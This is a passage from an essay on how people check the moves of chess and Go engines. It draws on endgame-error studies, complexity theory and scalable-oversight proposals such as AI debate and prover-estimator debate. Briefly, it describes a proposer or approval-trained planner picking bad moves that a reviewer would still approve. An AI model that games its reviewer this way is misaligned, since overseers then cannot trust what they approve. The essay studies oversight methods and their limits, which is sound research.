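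Browne had to find his moves, so his games don't show whether he would have recognised the right one if someone had pointed to it. Another endgame is better evidence. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a lone knight seemed to hold out against two bishops, and for more than a century every authority agreed that it was a draw. They had no clock and only had to judge the position, not find a brilliant move. Belle then proved that the bishops win, and that the longest wins in this endgame take 66 moves. Two of the reasons given above probably apply: the win was too long to calculate, and nobody had ever seen it played.

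Some tablebase wins are much longer. Wikipedia's *Solving chess* shows a position, found with a seven-piece tablebase, in which one side can force checkmate in 546 moves. After playing through a win of more than 200 moves, the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. The tablebase gives the result and the number of moves left, but no explanation that would help a person judge the next position. Many of these wins would count as draws in a tournament because they include more than 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. A player who called such a position a draw would correctly predict the tournament result, even though a tablebase that ignores this rule lists the position as a win.

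### Errors in millions of endgames

Tablebases also let researchers count mistakes on a large scale. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) examined 24.6 million decisions from fast amateur games on the internet and 880,000 from tournament games between top players, all in positions with at most six pieces. It counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

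The best predictor of a blunder was the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they call the blunder potential and write as β. If 12 of 20 legal moves are blunders, β is 0.6. A simple formula fits the data fairly well:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%.

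The difficulty of the position often mattered more than the skill of the player. Raising β by 0.2 increased the amateurs' blunder rate by more than a drop of 600 rating points did. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to tell blunders from sound moves, using equal numbers of each. It was right 75% of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings and 53% when given only the time left. Skill still matters a lot over a whole game because small differences on each move add up.

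They even found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they show, the player to move had a forced win and no reason to give it up. They don't explain why this happens, but stronger players may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in those positions, which would fit the research on patterns.

A reviewer can't use β as a warning, because calculating it requires knowing which moves are blunders. People have some sense of danger without it. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

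### Long wins

*Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) studies how the length of a win affects whether people choose it. It uses about 227 million endgame decisions by some 237,000 experienced players on the chess site Lichess. In each decision, the player had at least one winning move and at least one that threw the win away. For every winning move, Salant and Spenkuch looked up how many moves checkmate would take against the best defence.

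On average, about 15 of the 21 legal moves were winning, and players threw the win away 6% of the time. Someone moving at random would have done so about four times as often. Players chose a winning move less often when it led to a longer win. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of the win, about 18 moves, lowered the chance that they chose the move by 13.9 percentage points. They chose a losing move more often when the opponent needed longer to punish it, but this effect was small in absolute terms because they rarely chose losing moves.

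Players may have avoided the long wins on purpose because they like to win quickly, so Salant and Spenkuch also compared winning moves of the same length that left the opponent with more or fewer replies. More replies make a move harder to evaluate, but in practice they make the win slightly quicker, since the opponent has more ways to go wrong. Players were still 3.9 percentage points less likely to choose a move for each standard deviation increase in the number of replies.

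### What choices reveal about checking

These numbers reflect how well people find moves as well as how well they check them. A player who passes up a long win may have looked at it and misjudged it, or may never have considered it. Salant and Spenkuch argue that most players go through the moves one at a time and play the first that looks good enough. If so, players never examined many of the moves they passed up.

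Blunders are more informative, because a player who makes a losing move has usually decided it is acceptable. We can therefore learn something from data on players' choices about how people come to approve bad moves, but very little about how often they would reject good moves that someone else proposed, which is the mistake some professionals made about move 37.

Salant and Spenkuch ran an experiment that separates evaluating a move from finding it. They showed 3,966 online chess players up to 25 endgame positions each, with one legal move highlighted, and asked whether that move was winning, drawing or losing. The players had between five and 45 seconds per position, and correct answers earned them raffle tickets.

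A move is harder to judge when the checkmate is further away, even if the player is looking straight at the move. When the highlighted move was winning or losing, players misjudged it 31% of the time, compared with 67% for random guessing. Each extra move until checkmate added about 0.6 percentage points to the error rate, so players misjudged a win 40 moves away about 25 percentage points more often than an immediate one. The effect was larger, at about one point per move, when the researchers compared different moves in the same position, so it is unlikely that players misjudge long wins simply because they occur in more confusing positions.

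Most of the participants were amateurs, and they had only seconds. Grandmasters with half an hour would surely do better, though the endgame of two bishops against a knight suggests that time and expertise don't always help.

With drawing moves included, the players in the experiment misjudged 37% of the moves they were shown, while players on Lichess chose wrongly only 6% of the time. The two groups faced different moves, so this gap doesn't show that checking is harder than finding. A player with 15 winning moves only has to recognise one and can pick the simplest. The participants had to judge whichever move the researchers highlighted, and the researchers had deliberately included many long wins and losses. A person reviewing an engine's proposal is in the participants' position, because she can't swap the engine's move for one that is easier to judge.

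## What does complexity theory say about checking a move?

The players in Salant and Spenkuch's experiment misjudged a move more often when the checkmate was further away. Stronger players would make fewer mistakes, but some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size n, computer scientists regard polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as manageable and exponential growth, such as 2^n, as hopeless. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n has 31 digits.

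### Certificates and strategy trees

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is in NP, and the completed grid is the certificate. A hard 9-by-9 puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, so that some answers are far easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

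This works only for "yes" answers. No single completed grid can prove that a sudoku has no solution. The obvious proof is to go through every way of filling in the puzzle and show where each one fails.

"This move wins" is a similar claim, because it covers every reply the opponent could make. Suppose White claims a forced win in ten half-moves, five by each side, and Black has 35 legal replies each time. The obvious proof is a strategy tree, a complete plan with one answer to every possible reply. The tree has 35 positions after Black's first reply, 35² = 1,225 after the second, and 35^5, or about 52.5 million, after the fifth. A beginner could play through any single line in a minute and see White win, but the plan fails if even one line doesn't end in a win. Checking every final position at one second each would take about 20 months without a break.

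The tree is this large because Black has so many replies. If every White move left Black with one legal reply, the tree for a win of the same length would be a single line. The smothered mate comes close to this.

A computer needs far less memory than time to go through a strategy tree, because it can examine one line of play, erase it and move on to the next. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, and most researchers believe it includes much more. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, contains all of PSPACE and has its own complete problems.

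### Turning a formula into a game of Go

To show that a game is PSPACE-hard, researchers translate a problem they already know to be hard into positions of that game. They often start with logical formulas. Take this one:

(a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c)

Alice chooses whether a is true or false, Bob chooses b, and Alice chooses c. Alice wins if the whole formula comes out true. She can always win by making a true and then giving c the opposite value to b. If she makes a false, Bob makes b false and the first bracket fails. So "making a true wins" means that for every b there is some c that makes the formula true. Logicians call this a quantified formula and write it with the symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"):

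∃a ∀b ∃c: (a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c)

Alice's plan has to cover both of Bob's options. If Bob had 50 two-way choices to make, the plan would have to cover 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion. Deciding who wins these formula games is PSPACE-complete.

In *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, Lichtenstein and Sipser used the word game geography as a step between formulas and Go. Players take turns naming places, each starting with the last letter of the one before, and the first player who can't name a new place loses. Lichtenstein and Sipser replaced the places with dots and the spelling rule with arrows between the dots. Each variable has a fork where Alice or Bob chooses true or false by going left or right. After the last fork, Bob picks a bracket that he thinks is false, and Alice picks something in it that she thinks is true. If she is right, she wins at once. Otherwise,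 Bob wins on the next move.

They then rebuilt this map on a Go board. Black has nearly surrounded a White group so large that its survival decides the game. White's only way out is through a gap that leads into a network of narrow corridors, laid out like the arrows. White must get through them to connect to a safe group, while Black tries to cut off the escape. At each fork, one of the players chooses the direction, and a player who deviates from the intended moves loses within a few moves. Black can win exactly when Alice can win the formula game. A fast way to judge every Go position would therefore also be a fast way to judge every such formula.

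### Four theorems about Go and chess

The exact results depend on the rules, and each one concerns a version of the game on an n by n board:

- **Go without the ko rule.** Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that deciding who wins from a given position is PSPACE-hard. They didn't claim that it is PSPACE-complete, because they couldn't rule out extremely long games.
- **Go with the basic ko rule.** This rule stops a player from immediately restoring the previous position. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under Japanese rules, which use it, is EXPTIME-complete, as Wolfe (2002), in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, reports.
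- **Chess without a move limit.** Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete.
- **Chess with a move limit.** James Storer proved in 1983 that deciding whether White can force a win within k moves is PSPACE-complete if k grows polynomially with the size of the board. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) gives both chess results in this form.

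The move limit keeps every line short enough to store. Without one, the number of moves needed to win can grow exponentially with the size of the board. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) notes that the problem is in P if the limit k is a fixed number, such as three. But the computation required still multiplies with each extra move.

None of these theorems shows that Go is PSPACE-complete, though people often say it is. Hearn traces the claim to a textbook proof about a version of Go modified to rule out exponentially long play. Chinese and American rules forbid a return to any earlier position, and Robson conjectured that this makes Go even harder. The lecture notes for MIT's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014) still listed that as a conjecture.

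Go can be hard without long fights. Wolfe proved that it is PSPACE-hard even in endgames where the board has split into separate areas, each simple enough to analyse on its own. The hard part is deciding which area to play in first.

Demaine and Hearn explain in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that an EXPTIME-complete game provably has no polynomial-time solution, while a PSPACE-complete game has none if P and PSPACE differ. Neither result by itself rules out short certificates, which are short proofs that a move wins. A strategy tree is the obvious proof, but there could be a shorter one. If NP and PSPACE differ, as most researchers believe, no system of short certificates can cover every winning position in chess with a move limit.

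Some games with enormous trees have short proofs. Fraenkel pointed out in 2006 that the number of possible moves can't explain why chess is hard, because even a moderate game of nim has more and is easy. In nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 objects, and someone proposes taking two from the heap of three. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, or 001, 100 and 101 in binary. Each column now contains an even number of ones, and by a simple theorem, the player who has to move from such a position loses. A beginner can check the proposal in seconds without working through any sequence of moves. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess or Go.

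### A perfect judge would also be a perfect player

A judge who could correctly name the result of any position with best play could also play perfectly. She would try every legal move, judge each resulting position, and choose the move with the best result. That takes about 35 judgements in chess and 250 in Go, so finding a single move takes at most about that many times as much work as checking one. The difference may matter to a person playing on a clock, but it can't turn a polynomial problem into an exponential one. A method that let a weak player reliably check every move an engine might make would also let her play as well as the engine, given enough time.

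Conversely, someone with access to a perfect player can judge a position by having the player play both sides and seeing who wins.

The judge has to be good at all positions, though, not just one. Hex is a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. The proof shows who should win but not how to find a winning move, and Demaine and Hearn report that nobody knows a fast way to find one.

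Real judges also make mistakes, which widens the gap between checking and finding. Suppose that one of 35 legal moves wins and the rest lose, and that a reviewer judges each move correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If she judges all 35 and picks at random from those she approves, she finds the winning move only about a quarter of the time, because on average she also approves three or four losing moves.

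With the same numbers, a proposer who wants to mislead her and knows which moves she likes can search the 34 losing moves for one she would approve. There is at least one in about 97% of such positions. Her 90% accuracy applies to moves chosen without regard to her weaknesses, and a planner that has learned to win her approval may not choose moves that way.

Checking has a bigger advantage over finding when a proposal is long. A sudoku with 50 empty squares has 9^50 possible completions, so someone who can only recognise a correct grid can't feasibly find one by trying them all. An engine's move, by contrast, is one of a short list of options, and its quality depends almost entirely on replies that haven't been played yet.

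### Wentworth's argument and Christiano's reply

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people are wrong to conclude from P and NP that checking is generally easier than finding, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was writing a computer program that eventually stops running. This is easy, since an empty program will do, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

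Paul Christiano, who had helped develop AI debate as a way of supervising AI systems, replied that the intuition comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. A reviewer also doesn't have to judge everything she receives. If she can't tell whether a program stops, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

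Wentworth answered that asking again helps less if the other side is looking for something that will fool her. He also thought that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano agreed that it is very hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security flaw, but said that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that other AI systems could point it out. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard to confirm even then. Wentworth doubted that the lack of examples meant much, because people would tend not to notice such flaws.

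I think Wentworth is right about checking in general, and the link between judges and players supports his view for single moves in chess and Go. Christiano's reply is stronger where a reviewer can be selective. In a position with 15 winning moves, she can reject the obscure ones and wait for a simple mate. In some tablebase endgames, only one move wins and the mate is hundreds of moves away, so she would have no simpler win to wait for.

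Games also provide examples of flaws that are hard to confirm. If a move allows checkmate in two, anyone can verify the objection. But if a critic says that a move loses because of a quiet reply whose benefit appears 40 moves later, confirming the objection may be as hard as judging the original move, because it too is a claim about everything that could follow.

### Asking questions instead of reading the proof

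A reviewer can verify more claims if she may ask questions. In an interactive proof, she puts unpredictable questions to a prover that may be lying, and decides from the answers whether to believe the claim. IP is the class of claims that a polynomial-time checker can verify in this way, with only a tiny chance of error. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. A polynomial-time checker can therefore verify that a move wins in any game of polynomial length, without seeing the strategy tree.

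The method translates the claim about the game into statements about polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x + 1. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x. If the prover gives a false quadratic and the checker tests it at a value chosen at random from a million, she has at most a two in a million chance of failing to catch it. She repeats such tests until she has reduced the claim to a calculation she can do herself.

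This doesn't give a Go player a practical way to check an engine. Her questions would be about numbers that don't correspond to any position on the board, and to answer them correctly, the engine would have to calculate exact totals over the whole game tree, which no engine can do.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes replacing the single prover with two opponents. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns arguing for their answers, and a human decides which was more truthful and useful. The systems learn by trying to win. In the paper's Go example, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, proposes a move that a person can't judge without being about as strong as AlphaZero. But a second copy can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on until the game ends and even a novice can see who has the higher score.

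In the forced win over ten half-moves, the judge would see one of the 52.5 million lines. If White's claim is true, White can win whichever replies the opponent chooses. If it is false, a strong enough opponent will find a reply that prevents the win. The judge only has to assess the final position.

Irving and colleagues describe how each extra turn lets the same judge settle harder questions:

| What the judge sees | Type of claim | Class |
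|---|---|---|
| Only the question | She can work out the answer herself | P |
| One statement by Alice | There is evidence that convinces her | NP |
| Alice's statement and Bob's reply | There is evidence that survives every reply | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A polynomial number of turns | There is an answer to every reply, and so on | PSPACE |

They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the honest side wins if both sides play perfectly.

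One of their examples is counting prime numbers, where the judge can follow every step. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says 78,499 and has to give separate counts for the two halves of the range. If she gives the correct 41,538 for the numbers below 500,000, she has to give 36,961 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

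*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step's location, its two inputs and its output. For a calculation with about a million steps, that is 23 bits, 20 of them for the location. For every problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle, the amount the judge has to read grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

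These results assume the debaters are as strong as they need to be. Two copies of the same engine may both miss the reply that refutes a move, just as AlphaGo and Leela Zero both missed the right answer to Lee Sedol's wedge. If they do, the line they play proves nothing about the move. The human also has to judge the final statement correctly. That is easy for a Go score, but for arguments in ordinary language, only experiments can show how well people do it.

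### When neither side can find the flaw

An honest debater who knows that a claim is false may still be unable to show where it goes wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and credits its discovery to Beth Barnes, who saw it in experiments in 2020.

One example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one range contains a factor. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number, so he can't tell which range to challenge. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about it is true and she wins the debate. She can make this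 argument without knowing the factors herself.

Go players know a milder version of this from game 2, which Lee had clearly lost without the professionals agreeing on where.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim until a human can judge what is left. Alice earns points if Bob's estimate was off in the direction she named and loses points if it was off in the other direction.

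Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that her original claim is false, because he is sure that there is a flaw somewhere.

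Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computing power than Alice, if she makes only a few smaller claims at a time. But some correct arguments now fail, because an honest Alice can succeed only if her conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of the smaller claims. They measure this dependence with a number ρ. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

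A forced win in chess is much more delicate, because White needs a good answer to each of Black's 35 replies and a single failure refutes the claim. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two fail together, the whole claim has a 35% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 35, the same as the number of smaller claims. The protocol takes less work than checking the full argument only if ρ is much smaller than that number. It therefore seems better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of overlapping evidence than to the proof that a winning move requires.

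The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

### Growing boards and worst cases

The hardness theorems are about boards that grow without limit, but real chess has 64 squares and Go has 361 points. In principle, a finite table could list the right move for every position, and no theorem about n by n boards rules that out. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledge this, and add that their result doesn't necessarily apply to the best strategy from an empty board.

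The theorems are also about worst cases. Proving that Go is hard only requires showing that some positions are hard, and the networks of corridors in the proof look nothing like positions from professional games. The positions that players actually reach could be much easier on average. Hearn, who spent a fair amount of time trying to prove that Go without repetition is harder still, didn't think such questions were really relevant to programs that play Go.

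These hardness results apply to engines as much as to people. If judging every position on a large board takes exponential time, it does for an engine too. Complexity theory therefore can't explain why engines judge positions better than grandmasters do, since both are making estimates. AlphaGo could not have shown Redmond or Fan Hui a strategy tree for move 37, because it had only an estimate itself.

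## How do grandmasters check an engine's move today?

A grandmaster today can query her engine about a move for as long as she likes, which the commentators in Seoul could not do, although no engine can prove that an ordinary middlegame move is good. Within seconds, the engine lists its highest-scoring moves, with a score for each and the line of play it calculates will follow. Chess engines usually give the score in pawns from White's side, so +1.00 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn.

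AlphaZero's games are a good example because strong players had to make sense of them without being able to run the program themselves. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish in two matches, which DeepMind published in 2017 and 2018. For *Game Changer* (2019), grandmaster Matthew Sadler and women's international master Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games using other engines.

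### Questioning the engine

Some steps in checking a move rely on the grandmaster's own judgement, and others replace it. If a beginner with the same computer would do a step just as well, that step doesn't rely on the grandmaster's judgement.

A grandmaster usually starts by comparing the engine's first choice with its second and third. Suppose she has White and the engine gives +0.9 to a strange sacrifice and +0.8 to an ordinary move. She can play the ordinary move and ignore the sacrifice. If the ordinary move gets −1.5 instead, the sacrifice is the only good move by the engine's estimate, and she needs to understand it. She has to decide for herself how much a small difference in score matters. Levon Aronian, one of the world's best players, told Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess* that he was working with a five-year-old program. He cared more about reaching positions that suited him, since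 he would have to play them himself. This makes sense because an engine scores a position as if both sides will go on playing like engines.

Comparing scores can also show that a move people criticized harshly was only a small mistake. In *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, the Go player CDavis7M checked a move that a professional had called incomprehensible. KataGo estimated that the move reduced the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points.

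Next, the grandmaster plays the reply that worries her and watches how the engine answers. Sadler did this with a game he and Regan call "Endgame class". AlphaZero had a pawn deep in Stockfish's half of the board, which Sadler considered one of AlphaZero's strongest assets. AlphaZero let Stockfish take it and pushed other pawns, shutting in Stockfish's king and only bishop. Sadler looked for a better defence, and a knight jump to the centre at move 40 seemed natural to him. But when he tried it with his engines, he found nothing "resembling clear equality" for Stockfish. In one line, Stockfish's king was still stuck on the back row eight moves later.

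A beginner could not have done this, because he would not have known which reply to try. Even a grandmaster tests only the replies she thinks of, and has to trust the engine's search for the rest.

A grandmaster can also let the engine search for longer, and its first choice may change. Sadler and Regan describe one such change in AlphaZero during the 2018 match. Before any search, its policy network gave a bishop move a 30% chance of being the best move and a pawn push in the centre 10%. After AlphaZero had searched 64 positions, the pawn push had the highest expected score, at 87%, compared with 60% for the bishop move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero eventually played the pawn push.

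Letting an engine run longer takes no skill, but it doesn't always help. In another game, "Risky rooks", Stockfish retreated its queen into a corner. The move looked strange to Sadler, but his engines still chose it after six hours or more. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, imprisoned the queen and won 15 moves after the retreat. Stockfish was already under pressure, so the retreat may have been the best of several bad moves.

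More searching may also never expose an error in how an engine scores positions. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of the learning method behind AlphaZero, pointed this out in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). Deep Blue's search confirmed that a move led to positions with good scores, but the program did not check its scoring method. An engine that overrates exposed kings, for example, may overrate them just as much at the end of a longer line.

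A grandmaster can check a move with a second engine, and Sadler and Regan write that professionals often switch engines to suit the type of position. The grandmaster has to compare the moves the engines choose, because their scores may not mean the same thing. Stockfish scores a position by its best line, whereas AlphaZero averaged over all the lines it searched, giving more weight to those it searched most. If the engines disagree, the grandmaster has to decide which one to trust.

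A queen sacrifice from April 2025 shows how a person can help check an engine's move. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on AlphaZero's published design, gave up its queen for a knight in a game against Stockfish. That left Leela with a rook, a bishop and a knight against a queen and two rooks, a normally hopeless position. But The Spectator explains that Stockfish's queen and rooks had no way to get past Leela's pieces and pawns, which people can readily see and Stockfish could not. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

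Jouni, in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, later ran the position through an older version of Leela, which chose the sacrifice instantly. It evaluated the position at +0.85 for White after the sacrifice and +8.27 after Black's next-best move, so by its estimate the sacrifice was the only defence. Promenade, an engine related to Stockfish, did not predict the sacrifice, but it had searched for only about a second.

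When seven or fewer pieces remain, a grandmaster can look up the result in a tablebase. That result doesn't depend on her judgement or on an engine's estimate.

A grandmaster who still can't judge the move can have engines play the position out. In a 2020 game, according to notes on Lichess, the engine AllieStein moved a bishop while its queen was under attack. Sadler had engines play out the alternatives, retreating the queen or capturing the attacking rook with it, and White won after either move. A few games are weak evidence, though, because either engine may have made a mistake.

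### AlphaZero against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish without losing one. Doggers asked eight grandmasters at a tournament in London for their first reactions. Most were amazed, and Sergey Karjakin said he would pay perhaps $100,000 for access to the program. Nobody Doggers quotes called any of AlphaZero's moves a mistake. The grandmasters had seen few of its games by then, so they were mostly judging AlphaZero by its score.

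Maxime Vachier-Lagrave looked at some of the games between AlphaZero and Stockfish and noticed that Stockfish could rate its own position as fine for about 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning. Anyone who checked AlphaZero's moves with Stockfish alone would therefore have missed how good some of them were.

The grandmasters objected to the match conditions. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Klein reports that Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had to play without an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. Nakamura still thought AlphaZero would have won, but by less. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers that the fixed minute per move kept the engine from spending extra time at critical moments, and that Stockfish had far too little memory for storing positions it had already searched.

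DeepMind's second match met several of these objections. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, gives the new conditions:

| | Match published in 2017 | Match published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | One minute a move | Three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
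| AlphaZero's average score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

Luck can't explain either result. The standard error of a score measures how far it typically differs from the true average by chance. For the first match it was about 2.2 percentage points, so AlphaZero's 64% was more than six standard errors above an even score. Critics were right to ask about the conditions rather than for more games. AlphaZero's lead was only about half as large in the second match, which was played under fairer conditions. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero, so the conditions may not account for the whole difference.

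DeepMind also varied the conditions. AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time but lost with a thirtieth. With a strong opening book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games but still lost the match. Players learned much more from these tests about how far to trust AlphaZero than they could have from closely studying a few sacrifices.

### Thousands of games instead of one move

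Engine developers rely on results even more heavily. When someone proposes a change to Stockfish, volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one, and the project accepts or rejects the change based on the score. The developers would learn little from inspecting individual moves, because a small change can improve the engine's play in some positions and harm it in others, and they are far weaker players than the engine.

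Most improvements are small, so the tests need many games. A gain of 5 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.72%. If 60% of games are draws, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, and the standard error after n games is 0.32 divided by the square root of n. The lead of 0.72 percentage points equals two standard errors after about 7,700 games, of which the better version would win about 1,595 and lose about 1,485. A gain of 1 Elo point would take 25 times as many games.

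Even with 7,700 games, developers would miss a real gain of 5 points about half the time, because the measured score is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. They use a sequential test, which checks the results as the games come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Setting a larger number of games in advance would waste computer time on changes that are clearly good or clearly bad.

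Suppose the test has to decide between a gain of 5 points and no gain. If 60% of games are draws, a real gain makes a win about 3.6% more likely and a loss about 3.6% less likely, so each decisive game shifts the odds a little. If the developers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, the test stops once the results are about 19 times as likely under one assumption as under the other. This takes about 10,000 games on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test with the same risks.

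DeepMind used a simpler rule for AlphaGo Zero. A new version replaced the best one so far only if it won 55% of the games between them. Go games under modern rules almost never end in a draw, so over 400 games, a score of 55% would be two standard errors above an even score. For AlphaZero, DeepMind dropped this test and kept training a single network.

### Expecting to be the one who is wrong

An ordinary player who disagrees with an engine should usually assume she is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, generalized this idea. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some field, if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict. Its estimates can be wrong, but you can't tell in which direction. You also can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

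A chess engine's moves can be compared to share prices. These prices are often wrong, but someone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes in the prices of large companies over a month is almost certainly mistaken. Similarly, if an engine makes a move that a player didn't expect, the player should conclude that the engine is about to do very well or that the expected move was worse than the player thought.

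In the made-up example with 1,000 engine moves, the reviewer was wrong in 99 of her 108 objections, so she should expect to be wrong when she disagrees with the engine. Replacing every move she objected to would probably make the engine's play worse. But she can still use her objections to decide which moves to check with a second engine, because about 8% of the moves she objected to were faulty, compared with only about 0.1% of those she accepted. By checking those 108 moves instead of all 1,000, she would cover nine of the ten faults.

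Researchers could also test this idea by asking experts to judge randomly chosen engine moves, which would show how often the experts err. If the moves they rejected were mistakes no more often than the moves they accepted, their objections would not help identify the engine's mistakes.

Whether an engine is efficient relative to a player, meaning that the player can't predict its mistakes, would depend on the player and the type of position. Arbital treats engines as efficient relative to ordinary players but makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think, and says that some engine moves that look like mistakes really are mistakes. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in 2026 that players collect positions in which KataGo makes an error, so that its developers can train it on them. These are usually very complicated fights over whether a group of stones survives. Strong players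 can therefore say where KataGo is likely to make errors, so it isn't efficient relative to them in such fights.

An engine may well be better than any human at judging who is ahead. Shin Jinseo, the world's best Go player, beat KataGo in two of three games in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but that no human could match its judgement of the resulting positions. If Morse is right, Shin should trust his own reading of a fight more than his view of whether the result is good for him.

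### When two engines agree

When a grandmaster accepts a surprising move in a quiet position, she has usually ruled out the objections she could think of and is relying on the engine's record to cover any she missed. That record comes largely from games against other engines, including earlier versions of the same engine. A weakness that neither engine can exploit doesn't affect the results, so a million more games may not reveal it.

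A second engine helps less if it has the same weakness as the first, as when Leela Zero repeated AlphaGo's wrong answer to Lee Sedol's wedge. Suppose each of two engines misses one faulty move in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same faulty move one time in a hundred, but if the second misses 80% of the faulty moves that the first misses, both miss eight in a hundred.

Romstad was most excited that AlphaZero worked completely differently from Stockfish, which gave chess players two distinct superhuman programs. But he feared that the cost of training would put an end to the hundreds of engines with their own quirks. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network, which its developers train on data from the Leela Chess Zero project. The two engines still search differently, and in April 2025 Leela found a queen sacrifice whose point Stockfish missed.

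## Does a human add anything to a chess engine?

Stockfish missed Leela's queen sacrifice, but people can easily see why it worked. A person and an engine might therefore play better together than the engine alone. Players call such a team a centaur and have tested the idea in tournaments since 1998.

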